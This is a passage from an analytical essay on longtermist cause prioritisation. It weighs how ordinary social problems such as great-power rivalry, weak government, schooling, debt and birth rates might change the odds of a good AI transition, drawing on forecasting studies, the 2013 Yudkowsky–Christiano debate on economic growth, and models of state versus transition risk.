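He deliberately leaves out one more reason, that AI might end the dangerous period by putting civilisation under the control of something that can manage every other risk. This reason matters most for the question of AI and ordinary problems. If the transition makes its results permanent, the risk after a good outcome could be very low and the stakes very high. But if the transition leaves a dozen rival powers with much better weapons, the danger could last for centuries, and the outcome would look good only for a while.

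We don't have to be confident that the danger will pass. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that Thorstad's result holds only if there is almost no chance of ever bringing the risk close to zero. If there is just a 1% chance that a good transition leads to a safe period with 10^16 lives, the expected stake is at least 10^14 lives. This makes the formula's results 100 times smaller but leaves AI work far ahead of nets. The chance of a safe period would have to be about one in 200,000 to bring that part of the stake down to the 50 billion lives of the persistent-risk case, and nobody knows enough about the next thousand years to be that sure there won't be one.

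This reply seems right, but other objections can add to Thorstad's. He told Into AI Safety that he was writing a book that would combine many moderate objections to longtermism, because he doesn't think any one of them refutes it alone. This strategy is sensible because the reductions multiply. A single hundredfold reduction leaves 10^14 of the original 10^16 lives, but three leave only 10^10, or 10 billion, which is not many more than are alive today.

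### If outcomes come in degrees

The formula has so far allowed only two outcomes. Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, also divides outcomes in two. He says people who want to help humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that caring only about existential risk makes sense if likely futures are either extremely good or close to worthless. They think many futures may fall in between.

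With more than two outcomes, we multiply the value of each by the change in its probability and add the results. Suppose a worthless future scores 0 and the best one, worth 10^16 good lives, scores 100. An action that shifts a one-in-a-trillion probability from the worthless future to the best one is worth 10,000 lives, as before. Shifting the same probability from a future scoring 60 to one scoring 70 is worth only 1,000. An ordinary problem that makes the future slightly worse, without bringing disaster, therefore has to change the odds more to matter as much.

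But an action can now also do good without making catastrophe less likely. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and futures without catastrophe score 30 on average, so the expected score is 27. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.3, while raising the average score of futures without catastrophe by one point adds 0.9. The second change is three times as valuable here, although it may be harder to achieve.

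Following Maxipok can even lead to a harmful choice. Starting from the same numbers, a world government might raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe to 91% but be so oppressive that the average score falls to 25. By Maxipok, that government is the better choice, even though it lowers the expected score from 27 to about 23.

The room for improvement depends on how easily a surviving civilisation would reach a "near-best" future, which *No Easy Eutopia* defines as one with at least 90% of the value of a future in which things go exceptionally well. If most surviving civilisations would reach one, outcomes are nearly dichotomous and maxipok is a good guide, but if few would, maxipok leaves out most of what could be gained.

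A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, replied that maxipok can be a useful heuristic even if it isn't strictly true. This point is fair for someone choosing between two ways of preventing a disaster, but less helpful for judging ordinary problems, many of which may affect the quality of the future more than our chance of having one. For example, a campaign for farm animals probably does nothing to prevent extinction. But if it raised the average value of the futures in which we survive by a billionth of the value of the best future, it would be worth 9 million lives.

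## Which ordinary problems could change how the AI transition goes?

An ordinary problem can change the odds of a good transition only if it affects what people do with AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord calls a problem an existential risk factor if it raises the total risk of existential catastrophe without being such a catastrophe itself. Smoking is a risk factor in the same sense, because it makes several diseases more likely without being a disease.

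Ord measures a factor's contribution by comparing the risk we face now with the risk we would face if the factor were as small as it could be. His main example is war between great powers. He guesses that about a tenth of the next century's risk would disappear if we knew that the great powers would not fight one another. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* gives his estimate of the total risk as 1 in 6, so war would account for about 1.7 percentage points. Ord attributed roughly 60% of the total to AI. If war raises every risk in proportion (he doesn't say that it does), it adds about one percentage point to the risk from AI.

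Ord's figure is one person's guess, and other estimates are no firmer. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at between 0.05% and 2%. The top of that range is forty times the bottom, and the estimate excludes the indirect effects that Ord was trying to capture.

Suppose war does add a full percentage point to the risk from AI, and a diplomatic programme makes great-power war 1% less likely. The risk from AI then falls by about one in 10,000, which is equivalent to saving 800,000 lives in expectation if we count only people alive today. But a 1% reduction would be an extraordinary achievement for any single programme. Thousands of people in governments, universities and think tanks already work on preventing war, and 80,000 Hours thinks further progress would be very difficult.

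### What forecasters think would change the odds

The best attempt to go beyond one person's guess is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked each to name events that were reasonably likely to happen and would significantly change their own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers defined extinction as a world population below 5,000.

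The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions and put the most promising, plus a few others, to two groups. On average, the eight superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance of extinction from AI, and the eleven experts, all chosen because they were worried about AI, gave about 17%. Each person estimated how likely an event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. The relative risk is the second figure divided by the person's overall estimate of the chance of extinction. A relative risk of 1 means the event doesn't change that chance, and 2 means the event doubles it.

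The table shows the group averages for the events that bear most on ordinary problems.

| Event | Superforecasters: chance of event | Relative risk | Experts: chance of event | Relative risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social institutions decline by 2050 | 31% | 1.0 | 43% | 0.9 |
| AI arms race with no clear winner by 2030 | 39% | 1.0 | 38% | 1.1 |
| AI enters nuclear weapons control, or worries nuclear experts, by 2030 | 18% | 1.5 | not asked | not asked |
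| AI spending is high, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention, by 2070 | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |
| AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel or the like by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |

The decline of institutions, the event closest to an ordinary problem, hardly moved either group. The events that moved them more all involve AI directly. At first sight, this weakens the small-shift argument.

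But the study could not have detected an effect as small as the argument needs. A relative risk reported as 1.0 could be anything from 0.95 to 1.05. If the true figure for the superforecasters were 1.05, the decline of institutions would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction by one in 8,000, which amounts to a million expected deaths among people alive today. A reform that prevented a thousandth of that decline would still prevent 1,000 expected deaths. The result does count against the view that failing institutions are among the main things that decide whether we survive AI.

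There are other reasons not to rely on these numbers. Four to six experts answered each question. One superforecaster supplied nearly all of the 13.4 in the last row, by saying the event had a 0.5% chance but would raise the danger a hundredfold. The researchers picked the question about institutions at random from those that did badly in an earlier round. Most of the forecasts date from 2023, and Todd found that superforecasters have since badly underestimated AI progress.

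A more basic problem is that a conditional forecast doesn't isolate a cause. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of a forecast that the economy is more likely to be bad if the Democrats win an election, which might be true only because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, a war might both weaken institutions and make AI more dangerous, in which case saving the institutions would achieve less than the forecast suggests. Conversely, if institutions mostly decline in futures where AI develops slowly, their decline might look harmless even though it does damage.

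Alexander describes a possible remedy: forecast every combination of the other things that might matter, and change only one of them. Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human panel to forecast but not for an AI. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing the idea on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

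AI models already make some conditional forecasts about AI risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models estimated the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030. Their median estimate was 0.47%. The models also forecast how capable the best AI would be in six months. When each assumed a result at the optimistic end of its own range, its estimate of catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to 0.67%. If that reflects a real effect of speed, an ordinary problem could matter a good deal just by speeding up or delaying AI. But Alexander notes that AI models the institute tested about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

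Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that politics, geopolitics, the economy and culture increasingly determine how AI will go, and that people who forecast the technology well have forecast these much less accurately. Nardo's example is Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, whose technical predictions held up while most of its political and cultural ones didn't. Better forecasts of social events may be slow to come. If Nardo is right, ordinary problems now influence the transition more than they did a few years ago, and we know less about that influence than about the technology.

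### War and rivalry

Fear of falling behind a rival is probably the most direct way an ordinary problem could make the transition go badly. A government that expects its rival to use a better AI against it has a reason to cut testing short and keep its safety research secret. It may give AI control over weapons before anyone knows how the AI behaves in a crisis. It will also be less willing to accept inspections, without which neither side can safely slow down. A war would add money and urgency to AI development, as the Second World War did for rockets and nuclear weapons. All of this can happen within months, soon enough to matter even on the shortest forecasts for transformative AI.

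The experts in the study by McCaslin and colleagues thought an arms race would raise the risk of extinction by about a tenth. Their average answers, combined, imply that ruling out such a race would lower their estimate of that risk by roughly one percentage point. That is close to the figure for war derived from Ord, but the agreement is weak evidence because only four experts answered.

The question also defined an arms race in two ways. In the first, the American and Chinese governments each spend at least 0.5% of GDP on AI research over a two-year period, joint research between the countries falls by half, and neither economy pulls far ahead. In the second, private investment in AI reaches 0.5% of world output and no technology company dominates. The second definition doesn't require hostility between states, so forecasters who had it in mind were judging an investment boom, which may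 be why so few of them saw much danger.

Another interviewee named poor cooperation between the United States and China as a warning sign. The researchers proposed measuring it partly by things that have little to do with AI safety, such as a 30% fall in trade between the countries. This seems reasonable, because governments quarrelling about trade have fewer occasions to agree about anything else.

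The diplomacy of 2026 shows how much can depend on those occasions. On 11 September, two weeks before Presidents Trump and Xi planned to meet, Hendrix moderated a discussion in Washington about what governing AI now demands (*AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit*, 2026). Any agreement on AI would have to compete for the presidents' time with the two countries' other disputes, from tariffs to Taiwan, and a new quarrel over any of these could derail the meeting. Someone who eased one of those disputes could therefore help AI diplomacy without knowing anything about AI.

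### Weak or undemocratic government

A government can fail during the transition because it is unable to act, or because it acts and nobody can stop it. In the first case, a laboratory builds something dangerous and the state has no law that applies, no official who understands the danger, or no means of enforcement. In the second, a leader uses AI to replace police officers and soldiers who might have refused an order, and could make his rule permanent. Reforms that fix the first problem don't necessarily fix the second, because making a state more capable also makes it more dangerous if an autocrat controls it.

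In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, Brandt and Segal report that the foreign policy experts surveyed disagreed on almost everything except that no one is prepared to govern the AI that could be coming. This suggests that governments could improve, but it is weaker evidence for general reform than it may seem, because if even well-run countries are unprepared, being well run isn't enough.

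The forecasts in *Conditional Trees* also give some reason to think that a government's attention to AI matters more than its general health. In the question about declining institutions, any one of three changes counted as decline: a 40% fall in the share of their wealth or income that the richest Americans give to charity, a marked rise in corruption in the United States or Europe, or a 40% rise in the share of countries or people under autocracy. Forecasters expected these to have little effect on the risk from AI. The experts reacted much more strongly to a future in which AI spending is high, most profitable AI systems would be dangerous and Congress rarely discusses AI safety. On average, that scenario quadrupled their estimate of the risk, though part of the increase must come from the technical difficulty rather than the politics.

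The second kind of failure resembles the event that ranked first among the near-term questions for both groups, in which AI systems exclude many people from ordinary life. A country where AI kept 5% of adult citizens from voting in a national election would count. Excluding the one superforecaster with the extreme answer, the superforecasters' average estimate barely changed, while the experts' average nearly doubled. Courts that can overturn such a decision, and voters who can remove the people responsible, would presumably make the event less likely or easier to reverse.

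Elections make this channel fairly quick. If the transition has a 10% chance of coming each year, the higher of the two rates used earlier for slow projects, there is a 67% chance that it won't come within four years. At 2% a year, that chance is 92%. Rebuilding a civil service takes longer, perhaps ten years, and at the higher rate there is only about a 37% chance of finishing before the transition.

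### Education and public reasoning

Voters, journalists and officials will have to judge claims about AI that they can't check for themselves. If they judge badly, politicians have more reason to choose popular policies over good ones. Schools, better newspapers and better statistics could improve their judgment.

AI may well cause a serious accident. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. After an accident like that, a country might bring in sensible rules, ban something harmless or blame a foreign power. One expert interviewed for *Conditional Trees* hoped that a major AI disaster would lead the United States, China and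 others to coordinate closely on alignment. Such coordination is much more likely if people can agree on what happened.

Another expert's warning sign was the election of an American president with far more extreme conspiracy theories than Donald Trump's. The researchers' version of the question would also count a fall below 10% in Americans' trust in at least two of journalism, government and science. The question did not reach the main survey, so there is no estimate of how much difference such a president would make. The only evidence for this channel is that informed people find it plausible.

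Better schooling is also slow to take effect. A child who starts a better curriculum at seven can vote about eleven years later and will rarely hold a senior post before forty. Even with a delay of fifteen years, the benefit has a 22% chance of coming before the transition at the higher rate and a 74% chance at the lower. A course for serving officials or reporters could have an effect within months. Changes at universities could also help quickly. One question from the interviews was whether half of the top 100 American colleges would offer courses in AI alignment, and their graduates could be working in laboratories a year or two later. But a course on AI alignment is targeted work, so its benefits are not a reason to teach history or statistics to everyone.

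### Economic distress and distrust

Public debt, unemployment and expensive housing might affect the transition through politics. A government that already spends heavily on interest may have little left to support people who lose their jobs to AI. Those people may stop trusting the parties and experts who told them the change would be good for them. A politician can then win by promising to ignore the experts, including those who want AI companies to be careful.

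The last step could just as easily have the opposite effect. Angry workers might demand strict limits on AI, and those limits might give safety researchers more time. Economic growth is ambiguous in the same way on a larger scale, because a richer country can be more cautious but can also build more data centres.

Two of the experts' warning signs concerned this kind of decline. One expert mentioned people having fewer friends, falling faith in institutions and a retreat of democracy. The other imagined AI systems wrecking democracies and similar institutions while people failed to respond. In one version of that question, a possible criterion was a 30% fall in trust in the police, the courts or the political system in the richer countries of the European Union. Neither question reached the main survey. The distrust in the second example is also partly a result of AI, so we would learn little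 from it about distress that exists without AI.

How fast this channel works depends on the problem. A financial crisis can bring down a government within a year. Ordinary debt growth acts much more slowly. The official American forecast runs to 2056, eighteen years after Ord's median date for transformative AI. If debt affects the transition, it will most likely be because lenders lose confidence before the forecast burden builds up. Someone who wants to reduce public debt for the sake of the transition has more reason to worry about a sudden crisis in the 2030s than about the total in the 2050s.

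### Attitudes to animals and outsiders

Attitudes might matter most in futures where humanity survives. Developers train AI on what people have written, and decide how it should behave based partly on what they, their customers and regulators find acceptable. If hardly anyone objects to animal suffering, an AI may ignore it when designing farms or planning a settlement on another planet. If voters in rich countries care little about foreigners, their governments may share little of the gains from AI with the rest of the world. These choices would last if values became locked in.

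Extinction forecasts cannot measure this channel. *Conditional Trees* asked only whether people survive, so a future in which eight billion people prosper and a trillion animals suffer would count as a complete success. The low relative risks in that study therefore aren't evidence for or against the value of work on attitudes, but there is no better number to use instead. The case for that work rests on an argument about how AI systems get their values, and the weakest step is the claim that public opinion influences the people who choose those values.

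Because a few companies make that choice, the channel could be quicker than it looks. Public attitudes usually take decades to change, but a law can pass in a few years, and a company can rewrite the rules for its next model in an afternoon. Advocates who expect the transition soon would do better to approach lawmakers and developers than to wait for public opinion to change.

### Population and the supply of skilled people

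Raising the birth rate is the clearest example of a solution that is too slow. If a government raised it in 2027, the first extra graduates would appear around 2050. If the transition has a 10% chance of happening each year, a 25-year delay leaves an 8% chance that these graduates start work before it happens. If the yearly chance is 2%, that figure is 61%. More births can therefore help with the transition itself only if it comes late, whatever the long-run costs of depopulation.

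Nearly everyone who will build and govern AI in the next fifteen years has already been born, so the supply of skilled people depends on where they live and what work they do. An engineer who gets a visa can move within a year, while retraining an economist to work on AI policy might take two. 80,000 Hours says people who understand both geopolitics and the risks from advanced AI are in particularly short supply, and a country doesn't need a larger population to train a few hundred of them.

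An engineer who moves to California may join a safety team, but is more likely to join one of the much larger teams that make AI more capable. So we can learn little about the odds from the number of skilled people unless we also know how many do each kind of work.

Low birth rates may already be affecting politics, as in Fernández-Villaverde's example of Spain's pensions. But a policy that raises births now can't ease the pension burden before the 2040s, and until then the same workers will have more children to support.

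### Balsa Research

Some people who worry about AI have also tried to make society work better in general. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes mostly about AI and believes it could destroy humanity, announced in December 2023 that the first major project of his think tank, Balsa Research, would be to repeal the Jones Act. This 1920 law allows only ships built, owned and crewed by Americans to carry goods between American ports. His other targets were housing and the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires years of paperwork before many large projects can begin.

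In *Balsa Update and General Thank You*, Mowshowitz (2023) writes that despite "the craziness that is AI", he wants to look for chances to make the world saner, because a saner world is "better equipped to handle AI's challenges" and its people know they can do sensible things. The second reason explains why he would start with shipping. Balsa Research's *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in April 2024, lists momentum as one of the criteria for choosing an issue. Balsa prefers cases where the gain is clear, few people lose, and the failure to act visibly shows that something is wrong with how the country makes decisions. If Congress repealed an indefensible law, its members might be more willing to fix other things.

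Several steps separate that from any effect on AI. Balsa has to persuade Congress, and it says it will probably fail. A success then has to change how politicians approach unrelated questions, and that change has to last until they face an important decision about AI. Mowshowitz gives no estimate for any of these steps. The last two seem the most doubtful, since legislatures often pass a bad law the year after a good one.

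Work on ordinary problems may affect the AI transition more directly. A think tank that learns to commission studies and draft federal laws could later use those skills for AI, and Mowshowitz wrote that he was bracing for the possibility that Balsa would have to take a more active role. Cheaper housing would relieve some economic distress. Faster approval of energy projects would also make it easier to power data centres, which might bring the transition forward, so it isn't clear that every reform on his list would help in the way he hopes.

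Mowshowitz wanted the government to register large training runs and have the power to stop the most dangerous ones. Balsa left that work to other groups because several good organisations were already doing it, and he thought it better to support them than to start another. He had not decided that shipping matters more than AI. He also thinks the reforms are worth making even if they don't affect the AI transition, since they would still give Americans cheaper shipping and more homes.

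### The channels compared

When a channel has both fast and slow parts, the table lists them separately. "Too slow" means that the effect would probably come too late to affect a transition in the 2030s.

| Channel | Speed | Strength of evidence | Likely direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| War and rivalry | Months to a few years | Moderate at best: Ord's guess and a handful of forecasts | Less rivalry probably helps |
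| Weak or undemocratic government | Two to ten years | Weak for general reform, somewhat better for attention to AI | Competence and accountability together probably help |
| Schooling | Fifteen years or more: too slow | Very weak | Probably helps |
| Training and informing adults | Months to a few years | Very weak | Probably helps |
| Economic crises and distrust | Months to a few years | Weak | Unclear |
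| Gradual growth of public debt | Decades: too slow | Very weak | Unclear |
| Laws and company rules on animals and outsiders | Up to a few years | Argument only | Wider concern probably improves the futures in which we survive |
| Public attitudes to animals and outsiders | Usually decades: too slow | Argument only | The same |
| Migration and retraining of skilled people | One to five years | Weak | Depends on the work they do |
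| Birth rates | About 25 years: too slow | Strong on the delay, very weak on the effect | Unclear |

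## Can anyone tell whether the change is for the better?

Solving an ordinary problem helps the transition only if it makes a good outcome more likely, and nobody has established that it does for debt, economic distress or birth rates. People have argued longest about economic growth, which can pay for more caution or for more data centres. Work on poverty, health and education usually makes people richer, so the answer for growth would also apply to many other projects.

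### The 2013 exchange

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about dangers from AI, asked on LessWrong whether a world with slower economic growth would have a better chance of getting "friendly" AI, meaning AI with good goals. He expected the long-term future to depend on whether friendly or unfriendly AI was built first, and faster growth seemed to favor unfriendly AI. He had grown up believing that growth is good, and still thought this was an excellent first approximation for a future of steady technological progress.

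He thought friendly AI needed a mathematical theory of how a mind can improve itself without changing its goals. Each insight in such a theory builds on earlier ones, so the work takes years however many people do it. Someone building unfriendly AI can combine pieces that different teams developed at the same time, and can use raw computing power to make up for gaps in understanding. Extra money therefore speeds up the dangerous work more than the safe work.

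Suppose, with invented numbers, that the theory takes 20 one-year steps that must be done in sequence, while unfriendly AI takes 1,000 researcher-years of work that can be done in any order. With 40 researchers, unfriendly AI takes 25 years, so the theory is ready five years before it. If a richer world pays for 80 researchers, unfriendly AI takes 12.5 years and arrives seven and a half years before the theory.

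Yudkowsky said he would rather live in a world where the deadline was 2055 than one where it was 2035. He wanted to know whether a conscientious person should take or avoid any chance to speed up growth, and he was somewhat reluctant to publish his own ideas for doing so. He wasn't proposing a campaign against growth.

Paul Christiano, who later became a leading researcher on making AI safe, replied that the argument depends on a chain of five claims:

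1. Whether we get friendly or unfriendly AI matters more for the future than anything else.
2. We will find out fairly soon, and people have already begun the relevant work.
3. The result depends mainly on whether someone has a theory of stable goals in time.
4. That theory is hard, compared with building unfriendly AI, mainly because its insights have to come one after another.
5. A 1% boost to the economy this year noticeably changes how much AI research happens in parallel.

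Christiano gave none of these five claims a probability above 50%, and gave all five together less than 1%. Five independent claims at 50% each would have a joint probability of about 3%, so he must have thought some of them much less likely than 50%. He guessed that even if all five were true, a year of 1% higher productivity would make the future only 0.002% worse. Multiplying that by 1% gives an expected loss of 0.00002%, or one part in 5 million.

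Christiano called this effect "ridiculously tiny". By the small-shift formula, it is still equivalent to losing 1,600 of the people alive today, or 2 billion of 10^16 future lives. But he was comparing it with the other effects of growth, and he guessed that the benefit from a lower risk of war alone was several orders of magnitude larger.

He argued that growth helps because it speeds up most of what people are trying to do, such as research, teaching and improving governments. It speeds up wars and accidents less, and doesn't speed up ageing or natural disasters at all. A faster-growing world should therefore reach any given technology after fewer wars and with better-educated people. If somebody then has to decide whether to run a dangerous AI or wait, they are more likely to decide well.

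Yudkowsky answered that anyone can make a claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, and that a list of everything that had to go right for a moon landing would have made the landing look impossible too. He put the odds on the first claim at between 5 to 1 and 10 to 1, thought the second irrelevant, gave the third and fourth together between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, and gave the last at least 10 to 1. Together, these odds imply a probability of roughly 50% to 66%, compared with Christiano's 1%.

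He also argued that the size of the effect didn't matter. If AI decides the long-term future, he said, growth today has enormous consequences only through its effect on AI work. Nothing else is then comparably important, however small that effect is, so we only need to know whether it is good or bad.

This is the bottleneck argument again, with the same gap. Even if AI decides everything, growth could help through its effect on politics while hurting through its effect on the pace of research. Yudkowsky admitted that the many nice effects of growth might reverse his conclusion, and said the debate had made him question it but not yet reject it. He gave no estimate of those effects.

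Christiano's argument has a gap too. Yudkowsky had asked him to compare two worlds at the same level of technology, one of which had reached it ten years sooner. Both worlds are equally rich, so the claim that rich societies are wiser than poor ones can't settle the comparison. Christiano answered that the faster world would have had fewer wars on the way, but he offered no evidence that the number of wars depends on how many years pass rather than on how far technology advances. Neither man had data on how well the two kinds of research can be split among people working in parallel. Another LessWrong writer argued that growth without more people makes research less parallel, since each researcher gets more done in a lifetime before a beginner has to take over.

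Some of these arguments are now out of date. Christiano doubted that much of the relevant work was going on in 2013, but researchers were already training the kind of neural networks that led to today's systems. Yudkowsky expected safety to depend on a theory of stable goals. Companies have since built very capable AI without one, and much safety research now consists of experiments on systems that didn't exist in 2013, so having more time before those systems arrived would have helped less than he thought. AI's recent results in mathematics also cast doubt on the idea that a chain of insights must take AI as many years as it would take people.

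Economic growth also affects when transformative AI arrives less than it once seemed to, because investors can change spending on data centres far more quickly than growth can. If the economy grew by an extra half a percentage point a year and AI research grew with it, an AI that would otherwise have taken ten years of steady work would arrive about three months early. One large company could cause a delay of more than three months by holding back a model.

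### Getting to the same place sooner

Christiano defended growth against Yudkowsky, but he doesn't think that progress in general does much for the distant future. In an essay on progress and prosperity, he argued that technology and wealth must eventually level off. He cited the economist Robin Hanson's calculation that if the economy kept growing at a hundredth of its current rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, every atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about 10^140 times as much as modern society. Our distant descendants will therefore live after progress has leveled off, whether that happens a century earlier or later. If the world of 1800 had been replaced with that of 1900, the nineteenth century would have been much more pleasant, but the same later events would have happened a hundred years sooner.

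Christiano argues that progress brings problems forward almost as fast as solutions, because people create nearly all the dangers that could permanently change the future. He is responding to the usual argument that a more advanced society copes better with danger. He considers it about ten times more important to change which kinds of progress come first, and he guesses that, on balance, the social sciences help and the hard sciences do harm.

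A commenter objected that the timing of asteroid strikes and supervolcanic eruptions doesn't depend on how fast civilisation advances. Christiano agreed, and said that being a year further ahead is worth exactly as much as avoiding one year of the risk from such dangers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below one in 870,000 a year. Advancing all of civilisation by a year would then improve the odds of survival by only about one in a million, and no single project could come close to advancing it that much.

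Toby Ord found a further problem when he tried to model the value of progress in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). Economists usually assume that if everything improves a year sooner, people are better off in every later year. Ord pointed out that humanity will end one day, and that the value of speeding up progress depends on what determines when it ends.

Suppose the quality of life is 1 this year, 2 next year and so on, up to 10 in the tenth and last year, for a total of 55. Advancing progress by a year means skipping the 1. If the sun ends human life on a fixed date, people get an extra year at 11 and the total rises to 65. If humanity dies because of something it invents at level 10, the invention also comes a year early, nothing replaces the skipped year, and the total falls to 54. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album whose songs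 keep getting better, so that you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer.

He doesn't say which ending is more likely. He complains that historians and economists have documented the benefits of progress in detail without asking this question, even though the answer could reverse their conclusion. Saying that some kinds of progress are good doesn't help much, because if advancing everything would be bad and advancing vaccines would be good, advancing everything except vaccines must be even worse than advancing everything.

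The two possible errors differ in size, though. In Ord's bad case, humanity loses one year at today's standard of living, which is very little compared with a long future. But he holds the sequence of events fixed, so speed never changes whether humanity survives an invention, whereas Yudkowsky worried that it might.

### Risk per year and risk per step

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow the speed of progress to affect the chance of survival, and they conclude that faster progress is usually safer. Whether they are right depends on the distinction between state risks and transition risks, which *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) takes from Bostrom. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous situation, such as having nuclear weapons ready to launch, and it builds up for as long as the situation lasts. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from doing something dangerous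 once, such as switching on the first superintelligence.

If X is the sum of the risk at every moment, the chance of surviving is e^(−X). Suppose a dangerous stage of technological development takes a century at the normal pace, with an X of 0.1. The table shows what happens if we get through it in fifty years.

| Source of the danger | Survival at normal speed | Survival at double speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
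| Each year carries a risk | 90% | 95% |
| Each step carries a risk, whatever the speed | 90% | 90% |
| Each step is twice as risky at double speed | 90% | 82% |

In the first row, halving the time halves X. A world that stopped progressing there would face the same risk every year, and something would eventually destroy it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine going back to the technology of 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but humanity would live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if it repeated the century often enough, it would presumably fail to survive one of them.

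But if later technology never becomes safe, X is infinite and humanity dies out at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will become safe. As people get richer, a little more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they give up more of their income for safety. Risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. The 2024 version meets Thorstad's objection to Aschenbrenner's earlier model, because technology itself now raises the risk and the curve still appears as long as extra consumption loses its value quickly enough.

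Their example assumes 2% growth and an existential risk that is 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years. Under these assumptions, humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Suddenly advancing technology by ten years raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of risk.

The same kind of model can support more caution as well as more speed. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) concludes that societies should give safety more weight relative to faster growth as they get richer. Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, objected in a forum discussion of an early draft titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* that countries build dangerous weapons however rich they are, because they fear being conquered. This seems the most serious objection to applying the model to AI, where companies and governments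 fear losing a race.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can reverse their result. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable while technology speeds up, and the acceleration eliminates any chance that humanity will survive for ever. Growiec and Prettner similarly find that in a world run by AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, faster growth makes extinction more likely in any given year. Growth therefore improves safety only if the people who get richer can still decide how much to spend on it.

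AI probably belongs mostly in the second or third row of the table. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* classes superintelligence as a step risk, because soon after its arrival either a catastrophe has happened or the AI can prevent later ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed on step risks is ambiguous. Good policy can make speed safer even in the third row, because some precautions cover many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases protects against every laboratory in the city, so it costs less per experiment when there are more experiments. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula exaggerates the savings.

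A newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), concludes that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The business blog 2PM, in *Strategy* (2026), took this to mean that caution belongs in "steering and reinforcement, not in braking". But the paper also says, in a passage 2PM quotes, that faster growth raises transition risk if crowding experiments together makes them more dangerous. The safest growth rate can therefore be above zero but below today's.

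Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 1 in 6 in total and 1 in 10 from AI, so dangers other than AI add about 0.07 percentage points a year. If a good transition would end those other dangers, delaying it by a year is worth it if safety researchers use the year to cut the risk from AI from 10% to below 9.93%. That looks easy if only AI development slows, but a recession may also cut safety research. Whether the delay helps would then depend on which of the two the recession slows more.

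### When the sign is unknown

The estimated benefit and harm of faster growth are close enough in size that the answer depends heavily on judgement. A year of 1% higher productivity leaves the world about four days ahead. At a risk of 0.1% a year, skipping four days of that risk makes the future about 0.001% better. Christiano guesses that the same boost makes the future 0.002% worse if Yudkowsky's story is right. On these estimates, growth is good on balance only if the probability that Yudkowsky is right is below one third. Christiano puts that probability at 1%, while Yudkowsky puts it well above one third.

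Someone who has read both might put the probability somewhere between 10% and 60%. With 10^16 lives at stake, the expected effect of the boost would be a gain of about 70 billion lives at one end of that range and a loss of about 80 billion at the other. The same stake that makes small shifts matter also magnifies the disagreement. The boost's benefit to people this year is tiny by comparison.

Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness. Greaves's 2016 paper *Cluelessness* separates a harmless form of it from a troubling one. In the harmless form, helping an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds, which changes who meets whom and eventually which children are born. One of those children may become a dictator. These effects don't fade with time or actually cancel out, but it is exactly as plausible that walking past would lead to a dictator as that helping her would.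 The effects therefore cancel out in expectation, and we can ignore them.

The troubling form arises when we have some reasons to think an action's long-run effects are good, other reasons to think they are bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. Her example is bednets. Saving children changes the size of the population, partly because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. The effect on everyone else could be larger than the benefit to the child, and people can reasonably argue that the world has too many people or too few. A charity that provides health care may also lead people to demand less of it from their own government. These arguments are not symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

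Greaves explores the idea that someone in this position should have a set of probabilities, such as the range from 10% to 60%, rather than a single one. It is then unclear what the person may do. A liberal rule allows an action unless some alternative is better on every probability in the set, so the person may either promote growth or hinder it. A strict rule allows an action only if no alternative is better on any probability in the set, so the person may do neither. The small shift gives no guidance under either rule.

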